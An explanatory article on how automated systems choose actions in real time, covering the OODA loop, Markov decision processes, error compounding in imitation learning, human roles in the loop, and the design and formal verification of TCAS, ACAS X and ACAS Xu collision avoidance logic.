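# Real-time action selection by AI systems in military and aviation decision cycles

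## How choosing actions in real time differs from recognising patterns

Real-time action selection means choosing what to do next while the situation is still changing. Automated systems do this in airliners on a collision course, in warships under missile attack and, in test programmes, at the controls of fighter aircraft. The task differs from pattern recognition, the more familiar use of neural networks, in ways that affect how engineers can test a system and how far a person can supervise it.

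*μDopplerTag* (2026) uses a convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition, to recognise drones from micro-Doppler, the small frequency shifts that moving parts add to a radar echo. The network assigns a label to each echo, so an engineer can test it by counting the wrong labels it gives to echoes of known origin. If a detected object were heading for a ship, a second system would have to choose whether to turn the ship, fire or wait. Waiting is also an action, because the object keeps getting closer. Turning the ship changes what the radar detects next, and a shell can't be recalled once fired. Two competent officers with the same radar picture might choose differently.

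One machine often does both jobs, using the patterns it recognises to choose actions, and public debate tends to call both "military AI". Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to this habit in *Stop Saying "AI"*, arguing that a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. The same is true of praise, since a high score at labelling echoes is no evidence that a system can decide well when to fire.

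### The decision cycle

Military writers call the repeated sequence of sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting the decision cycle, or the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). The idea comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who retired as a colonel in 1975 and spent much of his retirement on briefings about why some forces beat others. According to Robinson's *OODA Loop or Coffee Break?*, Boyd started from 1974 test dogfights between two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17, then turned to the combats between American F-86s and Soviet-built MiG-15s in Korea. A pilot who can switch manoeuvres quickly leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already passed. Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a posthumous printing of the briefings, generally advises forces to work at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, to get inside the adversary's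 cycle, so that the adversary's picture of the fight is always out of date.

Boyd's idea of the OODA loop was more complex than the ring of four boxes usually drawn. *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (Slightly East of New, 2025), written by a collaborator who turned Boyd's pencil draft into a computer graphic in 1995, reports that the phrase "OODA loop" stands by itself on only five of 319 earlier slides, and that Boyd defined it on none of them. His later sketch in *The Essence of Winning and Losing* has "implicit guidance and control" arrows that run from orientation straight to action, bypassing the decision box. They represent responses that a person has practised until they are intuitive. This repertoire resembles what engineers call a policy, which is also a set of responses prepared in advance.

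The OODA loop provides useful terms for what follows, but its history is poor evidence that the faster side wins. Boyd put the F-86's kill ratio at about 11 to 1 and attributed it to the pilot's better view and hydraulic controls, which allowed faster observation and action. From Balloons to Drones' *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* argues that the ratio was inflated, and that this explains the high figure more convincingly. JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, doubts that the model scales beyond a duel between two fighters, since a large force contains many loops that run at different speeds. Armed forces still think in the loop's terms. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe military advantage as historically associated with going through the four steps more skilfully and faster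 than the adversary.

### Policies and the worlds they act in

A policy is a rule, table or neural network that maps each situation to an action. The standard model of the world in which a policy acts is the Markov decision process (MDP). Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define an MDP by five items: a set of states, a set of actions, a horizon (the number of steps), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward at each step. Some authors use costs instead of rewards. The value of a policy is its expected total reward over the horizon. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state, so the state must include anything from the past that matters, such as how fast an aircraft has been climbing.

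A policy works in a closed loop when its actions change the situation it senses next. A network that labels recorded echoes does not work in a closed loop, because its label for one echo has no effect on the next echo.

Developers can obtain a policy in several ways without writing it by hand. In reinforcement learning, a computer improves the policy by trial and error to maximise the reward. Imitation learning uses no reward and instead copies an expert, such as a pilot, from recorded demonstrations. If the model is small enough, a computer can calculate the best policy directly, as was done for the newest collision avoidance system for airliners.

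In the air, a policy cannot read the true state, although the discussion so far has assumed that it can. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the reasons: transponders report altitude in rounded steps, and errors in estimates of an aircraft's bearing persist from one measurement to the next. Theorists call this partial observability. One remedy is a belief state, a set of possible true states with a weight on each. The system then looks for an action that does well across the set. A recogniser can simply report its uncertainty, as in "drone, 60 per cent", but a system that chooses actions must still choose one, and waiting for a clearer return leaves it less time to act.

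### A late answer is a wrong answer

The standard MDP also leaves out computation time. *Retriever* (2026), a robotics paper, points out that the model assumes the environment does not change until the agent acts. In a real system, if computation takes δ seconds, the action at time t can use only observations made at or before t − δ.

If two jets fly towards each other at 250 metres per second (900 km/h) each, the gap closes at 500 metres per second. If one detects the other at 10 km, it has 20 seconds before they meet. An avoidance manoeuvre needs 8 seconds to open a safe distance, so it must begin within 12 seconds of detection. Tracking, which means collecting enough returns to establish where the other aircraft is going, takes 5 of those seconds and leaves 7 to decide what to do.

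If two jets will meet in 20 seconds, and tracking and manoeuvre take 13, seven seconds remain for choosing an action, which is a long time for a computer but a short one for a crew. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS, the collision avoidance system now mandatory on airliners, allows five seconds for a pilot to respond to its instruction. That would leave two seconds. If the closing speed doubles, the jets meet after 10 seconds, so even an instant decision would come too late. Detecting the other aircraft from further away helps more than computing faster. Two more kilometres of detection range add four seconds, whereas cutting computation time from one second to a millisecond saves less than one.

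Language models trained without time limits can perform badly when they must act before a deadline. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model to play the video games Frogger and Snake. In the timed versions, the game moved on after a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one by one, and an unfinished answer counted as no action. A model trained only on games that wait for the player lost at least 97 per cent of its reward under high time pressure. In Snake it scored 0.16 with 200 tokens per step and 0.02 with 50. When the researchers trained the same model with gradually shorter deadlines and gave it new observations while it was reasoning, it scored 0.85 at 50 tokens. A version that answered without reasoning was unaffected by the deadline but earned little at any speed. These are simple games,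 and the scores do not measure performance in aircraft. They do show that more reasoning can help or ruin a decision depending on the deadline, and that a model can learn to judge when it will help.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, found a similar trade-off in teams. They put four model-driven players into a shooting game that kept running while the models computed. Central control and more elaborate reasoning schemes improved coordination, but the extra delay could cancel the benefit.

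Old information is not always harmful. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, studied robot policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks. Policies that based each action on an observation several steps old did as well as, or better than, the usual policies, which carry out a short burst of actions from each observation. Objects on a table mostly stay where they are, but in the head-on encounter above, an observation half a second old is off by 250 metres unless the system corrects for the delay.

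### How small errors compound

Tests of pattern recognition normally assume that each new example comes from the same source as the training examples, regardless of the network's earlier answers. This assumption fails for a policy in a closed loop, because its own actions partly determine the states it meets. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much this can worsen the policy's performance.

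Let ε be the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert, measured on the states that the expert visits. Let the task last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each. Write J for total expected cost, π for the learned policy and π* for the expert. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

A rough argument gives the same figure. The chance that the policy departs from the expert at least once in T steps is at most Tε. After the first departure, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε. With ε = 0.001 (99.9 per cent accuracy per decision) and T = 100, the excess cost can reach 10. A network that labelled 100 separate echoes with the same accuracy would make 0.1 errors on average.

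The worst case described by the bound can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example from Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction, so one mistake makes every later prediction wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. With the numbers above, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 items, about 47 times as many as for independent predictions.

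Much depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Suppose the expert could take over after any single wrong action and finish the task at an extra cost of at most u, and let ε now be the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches. The excess is then at most uTε, or 0.5 in the same example if u = 5. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger to reduce this error rate. It runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. Robotics researchers still use variants of it, as in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026).

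Later work has narrowed the claim. Foster and colleagues proved that plain imitation, without consulting the expert during training, can keep error growth proportional to T if four conditions hold: the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the learner uses one rule at every step, the policies under consideration include the expert's own, and training uses logarithmic loss as its measure of error. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall against the expert, with rewards scaled for task length, did not grow as the task got longer. They also proved that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert acts with some randomness, as human pilots presumably do. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), however, found that errors grew strongly with task length, though less so under DAgger. It identifies the likely cause as misspecification, meaning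 that no policy available to the learner could reproduce the expert. This would be a problem for a system that copies a pilot who relied on cues its sensors do not record.

T²ε therefore shows how large the error can become, but it is a poor forecast of the actual error. It still implies that even close agreement with recorded flights cannot establish that a policy is safe to fly. Establishing that requires running the policy in a closed loop and observing where it ends up.

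### Opponents, irreversible actions and missing labels

A Markov decision process (MDP) has fixed transition probabilities, which describe the weather fairly well but an enemy poorly, because an enemy can study a policy and adapt to it. Boyd's editor, Grant Hammond, lists variety among the ingredients of Boyd's strategy and explains it as a way to deny an adversary any pattern to recognise. White (2026), of the US Army War College, warns that an enemy could feed false signals into sensors to provoke a predictable response. When both sides automate, each policy becomes part of the other's environment. White compares the danger to the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped roughly a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. No military data supports this analogy, but the mechanism requires only two fast closed loops joined together.

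Average accuracy also does not distinguish a mistake that wastes a few seconds from one that destroys an aircraft. Foster and colleagues measure this difference with the recoverability parameter, which is the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause when the expert takes over straight afterwards. The loss is close to zero for a small heading error in empty sky, but no later skill can reduce the loss from a missile fired at an airliner. Two policies with the same error rate can therefore cause very different losses if one makes its errors in routine turns and the other in launches. Inaction can be just as irreversible once the last moment for a manoeuvre has passed.

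Errors are also harder to define when a system chooses actions. Whether an echo came from a drone has a correct answer, but many decisions do not. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, note that commanders with different priorities can reach very different decisions from the same information. The problem arises even in collision avoidance, where everyone agrees on the goal. A system that ordered a manoeuvre at the slightest doubt might prevent more collisions, but needless alerts distract pilots and teach them to distrust the system. Designers have to decide how many false alarms one avoided collision is worth and set the system's penalties accordingly. Testers then score outcomes such as separation, losses and alert rates, and the value of the score depends on how well those outcomes are weighted.

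### The three positions of the human

A person can be in, on or out of the loop of such a system. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens, as a pilot does when receiving an instruction from TCAS and flying the manoeuvre. When a person is on the loop, the system acts by itself, but the person can stop an action under way. A person out of the loop neither approves nor stops actions in real time. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted by Hepworth and colleagues. This definition covers such systems whether or not their operators can still step in.

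The positions describe an arrangement at the moment of action, and the same machine can often run in any of them. The time available limits the choice. In the example of the two jets, a person in the loop has seven seconds, minus the time the response takes, to read the display, understand it and approve. A person on the loop has a similar problem, because a veto works only if the person notices the error and reaches the switch before the action takes effect. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, can make both the approval and the veto less effective.

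People who are out of the loop still make decisions, but they make them earlier. White describes a drift from the OODA loop towards what he calls "predict-act", in which software forecasts an event and responds as soon as its confidence passes a set threshold. The commander's job is then to choose that threshold, setting it close to certainty in an ambiguous crisis and lower in a fast defensive fight where delay is fatal. Governments disagree about whether a choice made hours beforehand amounts to meaningful human control.

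### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can show whether a system that selects actions in real time is fit for use. Decision theory identifies the best action in a model, and a mathematical proof covers every case its assumptions allow, but neither can show that the model matches real conditions. Simulation can test millions of encounters, but its results also depend on the model being accurate. A runtime guard catches only the dangers its designers specified. Flight tests and trials with people use real aircraft and crews, but there are too few of them to reveal a rare failure. Service records come from actual operations but accumulate slowly. According to figures from Katz and colleagues, jet transports have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours and fly about 75 million hours a year, which works out to nearly nine years between collisions on average. Combat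 records contain more events but hardly any controlled comparisons. Regulators and commanders therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence, choosing each to cover gaps in the others.

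## Computing the best action in advance: aircraft collision avoidance

Avoiding a collision between aircraft is a small enough problem that a computer can work out the best action for every situation before take-off. An encounter usually involves two aircraft, lasts less than a minute and gives the pilot only a few manoeuvres to choose from. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, uses rules that engineers wrote by hand, but its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), uses a table of scores that a computer calculated from a model of encounters. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

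### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft up to once a second. As Kuchar and Drumm explain in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and TCAS calculates the distance from the time the reply takes to arrive. It then projects both flight paths in straight lines and divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to closest approach. If that time and the predicted separation are both below set thresholds, TCAS issues a collision advisory, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, depending on altitude.

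TCAS chooses between up and down by calculating where the aircraft would end up after a standard climb and after a standard descent. Both calculations allow five seconds for the pilot to react, then a vertical acceleration of a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet per minute. They assume that the other aircraft, called the intruder, continues in a straight line. TCAS normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation at closest approach. However, if the aircraft can get enough separation without crossing the intruder's altitude, TCAS generally picks the direction that avoids crossing, even when crossing would give more separation (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*).

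The last step is to find the weakest advisory that gives enough separation. In Kuchar and Drumm's example, an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute and needs 400 feet of separation. Slowing the descent to 500 feet per minute is just enough, so TCAS advises that. If the intruder were 100 feet higher, the advisory would be "don't descend", and if it were 200 feet higher, the advisory would be "climb". TCAS repeats its calculations as the encounter develops and can strengthen an advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction.

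### Why the rules became hard to change

The full logic is much longer than these steps because straight-line forecasts fail in several ways, which engineers had to fix one at a time. For instance, when one aircraft slowly overtakes another, the two can be very close while the calculated time to closest approach is still long, because the closing speed is so low. The designers therefore added a second time estimate, based on when the intruder would enter a safety buffer around the aircraft. That estimate also needed limits, and other rules cover uncertain tracks, nuisance alerts and reversals.

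Kochenderfer and colleagues report that by 2010 the logic contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost", and that a recent attempt to correct one part had caused unexpected effects in others. Changing the reversal rules after the 2002 Überlingen collision required a joint American and European study that ran from 2004 to 2006. Kuchar and Drumm report simulations of encounters in which one pilot disobeyed the advisory. Where the new rules made a difference, they increased separation in 92 per cent of cases, but in 2 per cent they produced a near mid-air collision (two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) that the old rules would have avoided.

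A more basic weakness is that TCAS plans for a single future in which the pilot responds as expected. Kuchar and Drumm compared this assumption with radar records from the Boston area from June 2005 to January 2006. Only 13 per cent of responses to climb advisories began within five seconds and reached 1,500 feet per minute. Another 63 per cent were in the right direction but slower or gentler. The remaining 24 per cent were in the wrong direction, in some cases probably because the pilot could see the intruder and judged the climb unnecessary.

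A collision avoidance system can consider all the possible futures and weight each by its probability. If it planned for the worst possible future instead, it would alert constantly, because almost any nearby aircraft could turn into a threat. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes a prototype of this approach developed at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and includes numbers that show in detail how such a system works.

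### The encounter as a Markov decision process

The prototype treats an encounter as an MDP with five state variables: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the status of the current advisory. The state includes the advisory because a pilot told to descend two seconds ago is about to descend, although the aircraft's motion does not show it yet.

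The prototype has six advisories, which are climbs and descents of different strengths, plus "clear of conflict", meaning no action is needed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 advisories for the full ACAS X for airliners. ACAS Xu, a version for drones, also issues turns. Its horizontal logic uses seven state variables to select a weak or strong turn to either side, or no advisory, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026).

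The transition probabilities represent uncertainty about how the aircraft will move and when the pilot will respond. Each second, the intruder receives a random vertical acceleration from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared in the basic version. The pilot's own aircraft receives the same kind of random acceleration until the pilot starts to follow an advisory. The designers first assumed that the pilot took exactly five seconds to respond. A later version gave the pilot a one-in-six chance of responding at each second after a first advisory, for an average delay of five seconds, and a one-in-four chance after a changed advisory, for an average of three.

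The designers assign costs to events they want the system to avoid. A near mid-air collision costs 1, a first alert 0.01, a reversal 0.01 and a strengthening 0.009, so a hundred first alerts are as bad as one near mid-air collision. Each second without an advisory earns a reward of 0.0001, so that the system stops alerting once the danger has passed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the values somewhat arbitrarily, and Katz and colleagues stress that the values need careful tuning in an operational system.

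### Working backwards from the collision

Dynamic programming finds the best action by starting at the end of the encounter, where the cost is known, and moving back one step at a time. Let J₀(s) be the cost of ending in state s, and let Jₖ(s) be the lowest expected cost with k steps to go. Then

Jₖ(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) Jₖ₋₁(s′) ].

C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

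A toy encounter shows the method. The only state variable is the altitude gap, a whole number that is positive when the pilot's aircraft is above the intruder. A gap of 0 at the end is a collision and carries a penalty of 100. Waiting has no penalty and changes the gap by −1, 0 or +1 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses the same probabilities for random accelerations in an open model of ACAS X. Climbing and descending each carry a penalty of 1. Climbing raises the gap by 1 with probability 0.8, and descending lowers it by 1 with the same probability; otherwise the gap stays the same.

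One step before the end, waiting at gap 0 leaves a 50 per cent chance of collision, so its expected penalty is 50. Climbing or descending has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21. At gap 1, waiting has an expected penalty of 25 because the gap may close, whereas climbing removes the danger and has a penalty of 1. At gap 2, no single step can cause a collision, so waiting has no penalty.

These results (21, 1 and 0) become the future costs for the step before. Two steps from the end, climbing at gap 0 costs 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 6. Waiting costs 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 21 + 0.25 × 1 = 11. At gap 2, waiting costs 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, less than the 1 that climbing costs. Repeating this for earlier steps gives this table of lowest expected costs. Negative gaps have the same costs, with descending in place of climbing.

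| Steps before the end | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 21 (climb or descend) | 1 (climb) | 0 (wait) |
| 2 | 6 (climb or descend) | 1.20 (climb) | 0.25 (wait) |
| 3 | 3.16 (climb or descend) | 1.44 (climb) | 0.43 (wait) |
| 4 | 2.30 (wait) | 1.62 (wait) | 0.59 (wait) |

Four steps before the end, the best action at gap 0 is to wait, even though the aircraft are at the same altitude and on course to collide. Climbing at once has a penalty of 2.78, against 2.30 for waiting. There is a 50 per cent chance that the gap will open by itself in the next step, and if it doesn't, there is still time to climb. At gap 1 the penalties for the two actions are almost equal, at 1.63 and 1.62.

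The prototype behaves in a similar way. When both aircraft are level and close to the same altitude, it delays an alert that it would give at once if the intruder were somewhat higher or lower. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) report that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has no such delay. Waiting a few seconds shows which aircraft will end up higher, so the system avoids some unnecessary alerts and some advisories that it would later have to reverse.

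### The price of an alert

How long the system waits depends on the costs as well as the probabilities. Suppose climbing in the toy encounter had a cost of 26 instead of 1. At gap 1, one step before the end, waiting would still have a cost of 25, so the system would wait, despite a one-in-four chance of collision. The calculation is correct, but few passengers would agree with the cost it uses for climbing.

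Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos measured this trade-off in simulated encounters based on nine months of radar data. They used a cautious variant of the prototype that plans for the worst of three levels of random acceleration. When they raised the penalty for an alert from 0.01 to 0.1, the share of encounters with an alert fell from 96 to 83 per cent, while the probability of a near mid-air collision rose about tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.29 per cent. With TCAS, both figures were higher than at the second setting: 93 per cent of encounters had an alert and 1.13 per cent had a near mid-air collision. A better method can therefore improve safety and reduce alerts at the same time, but its designers still have to trade one against the other.

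### From the calculation to the cockpit

The state variables are continuous, so the designers divide each into steps, such as 100 feet of altitude or one second of time. The prototype's grid has 8.7 million states. Calculating the costs took less than a minute on one processor core, and the table fills 263 megabytes. Computing such a table was not feasible when engineers first developed TCAS. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, there are more possible paths through such a model than particles in the universe, but dynamic programming does not have to list them, because each state's cost accounts for everything that can follow from it.

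Every added variable multiplies the size of the grid. Because climbing and descending hardly affect horizontal motion, the designers could limit this growth by using two smaller tables. One gives a score for each vertical action at every possible time until horizontal separation is lost. The other gives the probability of each of those times, based on the horizontal positions and speeds. The system combines them during flight. The two tables take up about 500 megabytes, whereas a single table covering all the variables would need more than a terabyte. Julian and Kochenderfer reduce storage further by replacing their 1.22-gigabyte table with small neural networks, which raises the question of how to prove that the networks are safe.

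Every second in flight, the system finds the grid points around the current state, averages their stored costs for each action and selects the action with the lowest average. This takes less than a millisecond. In one simulated head-on encounter, the prototype's expected costs were 0.012 for descending, 0.013 for waiting and 0.020 for climbing, so it advised a descent. Manufacturers no longer have to translate complicated rules into code, and updating the system means loading a new table.

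Storing the costs of all the actions, and not just the best one, also lets designers have the system add costs during flight for things the model leaves out. Katz and colleagues give the example of a penalty on descending near the ground.

### Acting on an uncertain state

The lookup described so far needs to know the state, but sensors only provide a belief state, in which each possible state s has a probability b(s). ACAS X handles this with a method called QMDP. It averages the cost of each action over the possible states and selects the action with the lowest average:

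π(b) = argminₐ Σ b(s) J(s, a).

In the toy encounter, suppose that two steps remain and the sensors give a 60 per cent chance that the gap is +1 and a 40 per cent chance that it is −1. The penalty for a climb is 1.20 if the aircraft is above the intruder but 18 if it is below, because it then moves towards the intruder's altitude. Weighted by these probabilities, the average penalty is 7.92 for a climb, 11.28 for a descent and 5.75 for waiting. QMDP therefore waits, even though a manoeuvre would be best in either state if the system knew the gap. A system that relied on the most likely state would climb.

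QMDP treats all uncertainty about the state as if it will vanish at the next step, which is a known flaw. The expected cost of 5.75 for waiting depends on this assumption. If no new information arrived before the end, waiting now and then making the best choice possible without it would have an expected cost of 22, compared with 14.80 for climbing twice, so climbing would be better. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that QMDP tends to fail on problems where some actions reveal much more about the state than others. They consider this a minor concern for collision avoidance, because new measurements arrive every second whether the aircraft climbs, descends or flies level. Where measurement errors persist, however, QMDP will overestimate the benefit of waiting.

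### Two equipped aircraft, or several intruders

If both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, they must not both climb or both descend. TCAS and ACAS X use the same simple protocol to prevent this, so the two systems can work together. The aircraft whose transponder has the lower identification number chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". In ACAS X, the receiving system adds a large penalty to every action that would break this instruction. Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs. According to Katz and colleagues, two aircraft meeting head-on should turn in the same direction, but if one is overtaking the other they should turn in opposite directions. The drone version of ACAS X therefore has a second table just for choosing the message.

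Adding state variables for each further intruder would make the table far too large. TCAS finds an advisory for each intruder separately and applies further rules if the advisories conflict. ACAS X looks up the costs for each intruder separately, takes each action's highest cost across all intruders, and selects the action for which that cost is lowest. If intruders are equally close on both sides, for example, turning either way may be equally bad, and the system advises no turn. This method is an approximation because the table has no entries for encounters between three aircraft.

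### What "optimal" means

The policy is optimal only in the sense that no other policy has a lower expected cost in the modelled world, given the chosen costs. Even this is only approximately true once the designers have divided the state into a grid and used QMDP. The policy may not be optimal if the world differs from the model. Suppose that in the toy encounter a climb succeeds 40 per cent of the time instead of 80. At gap 0, one step before the end, the table still gives an expected cost of 21 for climbing, so the policy is still to climb. The true expected cost of climbing is 61, compared with 50 for waiting.

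Assumptions about pilots matter in the same way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that safety can suffer when real pilots depart from the fixed response the logic was optimised for. The 2011 report compares two models of a pilot who does not respond at once when an advisory changes. In the first, the pilot stops following any advisory, and in the second, the pilot keeps following the old one. For two level aircraft with a descent advisory in force, the optimal policy under the second model reverses the advisory in more situations, because a pilot who is still descending needs more time to reverse. It also chooses a steeper descent in some states, which the optimal policy under the first model never does.

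An early version of the prototype also treated the encounter as over once the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally. That works when they meet head-on, because they pass in a moment, but aircraft on nearly parallel paths can stay that close for many seconds, during which an advisory could still help. The designers had to extend the model beyond that point so that the table would include advisories for this situation.

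Some errors in the model do little harm. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos optimised the prototype for one level of random acceleration and tested it at others, from zero to almost double that level. It performed worse when the actual level was higher than the modelled one, but it remained well ahead of TCAS at every level tested. It also outperformed TCAS in the radar-based encounters, which are structured quite differently from the model used to compute the table. These tests do not cover errors that the researchers did not anticipate.

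The model behind one version of ACAS X had a more serious omission. Its designers left out aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways because these approaches carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake. In simulations that Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012, this version issued 40 per cent fewer alerts than TCAS overall but 38 per cent more during parallel approaches. The researchers wrote that correcting this might require extra information from the adjacent aircraft.

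## Mathematical proof about neural networks that choose manoeuvres

The table of scores in ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X, is too big for the computers in many aircraft. For horizontal manoeuvres alone, the dynamic programming calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a thinned-out version that was still more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so they trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. The networks needed less than 3 megabytes, and the researchers estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would fit on older avionics.

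The first attempt, a single large network, chose the same advisory as the table at 98 per cent of grid points but took 50 times as long to run. That was too slow for a system that may have to handle 30 intruders every second. Splitting the work among 45 small networks solved the problem, because only one has to run for any given state. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). In 10 million simulated encounters, the 45 networks led to slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table (1.45 per 10,000 encounters, against 1.47), though they reversed their advisories slightly more often.

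A network gives an answer for every possible input, including those between the table's grid points, and even 10 million simulations test only some of these answers. Formal verification aims to cover them all by mathematical proof. The 45 networks became a standard test for verification methods because they are small and have an obvious safety purpose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still lists them among its benchmarks. They are only a research prototype, and the ACAS Xu standard itself uses tables.

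### Proofs about a single advisory

An open-loop property concerns a single run of a network, such as a requirement to advise a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. Closed-loop safety means that no sequence of advisories during an encounter can end in a near mid-air collision, given how the aircraft move after each one. A network can have the open-loop property and still be unsafe. If it alternates between "strong left" and "strong right", it advises a turn every second, but the drone keeps flying almost straight.

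Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved open-loop properties of the 45 networks, which were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could handle. Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that would violate a property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds.

The hidden nodes make this search difficult. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If an analyst knew which nodes had positive sums, the network would reduce to a linear formula that is easy to check. But each network has 300 hidden nodes, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

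A network with two hidden nodes shows how a proof can work. Let the nodes be ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), let the output be their sum, and let x lie between −1 and 1. Each node is between 0 and 1, so adding their upper bounds shows that the output is at most 2. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter bound. If x is 0 or more, the second node is 0 and the output is x. If x is negative, the first node is 0 and the output is −x. In both cases the output is at most 1. Splitting is exact but doubles the work each time, while simple bounds are quick to calculate but often too loose.

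Reluplex limits how often it splits a node into two cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems, by letting a node's input and output temporarily break the ReLU rule and then repairing them. It splits a node only after repairing it five times, and often only about 10 per cent of the nodes needed splitting.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The proofs took about eight hours of computing. Their program took 110 hours to prove another property for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network disagreed with the original table, an error that simulations had already shown signs of.

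Proving properties of these networks is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, so a small numerical error could in principle invalidate a proof. Rounding still causes disputes. Ladner and colleagues report that when an input only just violates a property, whether it counts as a violation can depend on the software that runs the network.

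### From one advisory to a whole encounter

A closed-loop proof also needs a model of how the aircraft move. Julian and Kochenderfer attempted such a proof for their simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. They divided the possible states into small cells. For each cell, they calculated every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it, and then every cell the aircraft could reach one second later. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no near mid-air collision, the system is safe at all future times.

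The proof worked for vertical manoeuvres against an intruder in level flight, even when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. It failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond, because the network could keep reversing its advisory while the pilot was still following an old one. Preventing repeated reversals made the proof work again.

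The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, much as the simple bounds overestimated the output of the two-node network, so a failed proof does not mean that the system is unsafe. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues had the same difficulty with the actual ACAS Xu networks in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). They considered two aircraft at the same altitude, flying at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second. After 12 days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3 per cent of the starting states but could not determine whether the other 9.7 per cent were safe.

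### Searching backwards for collisions

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove closed-loop safety over the networks' full range of speeds and directions. They changed the system to round the positions, speeds and heading before passing them to a network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run it on each one without analysing its nodes.

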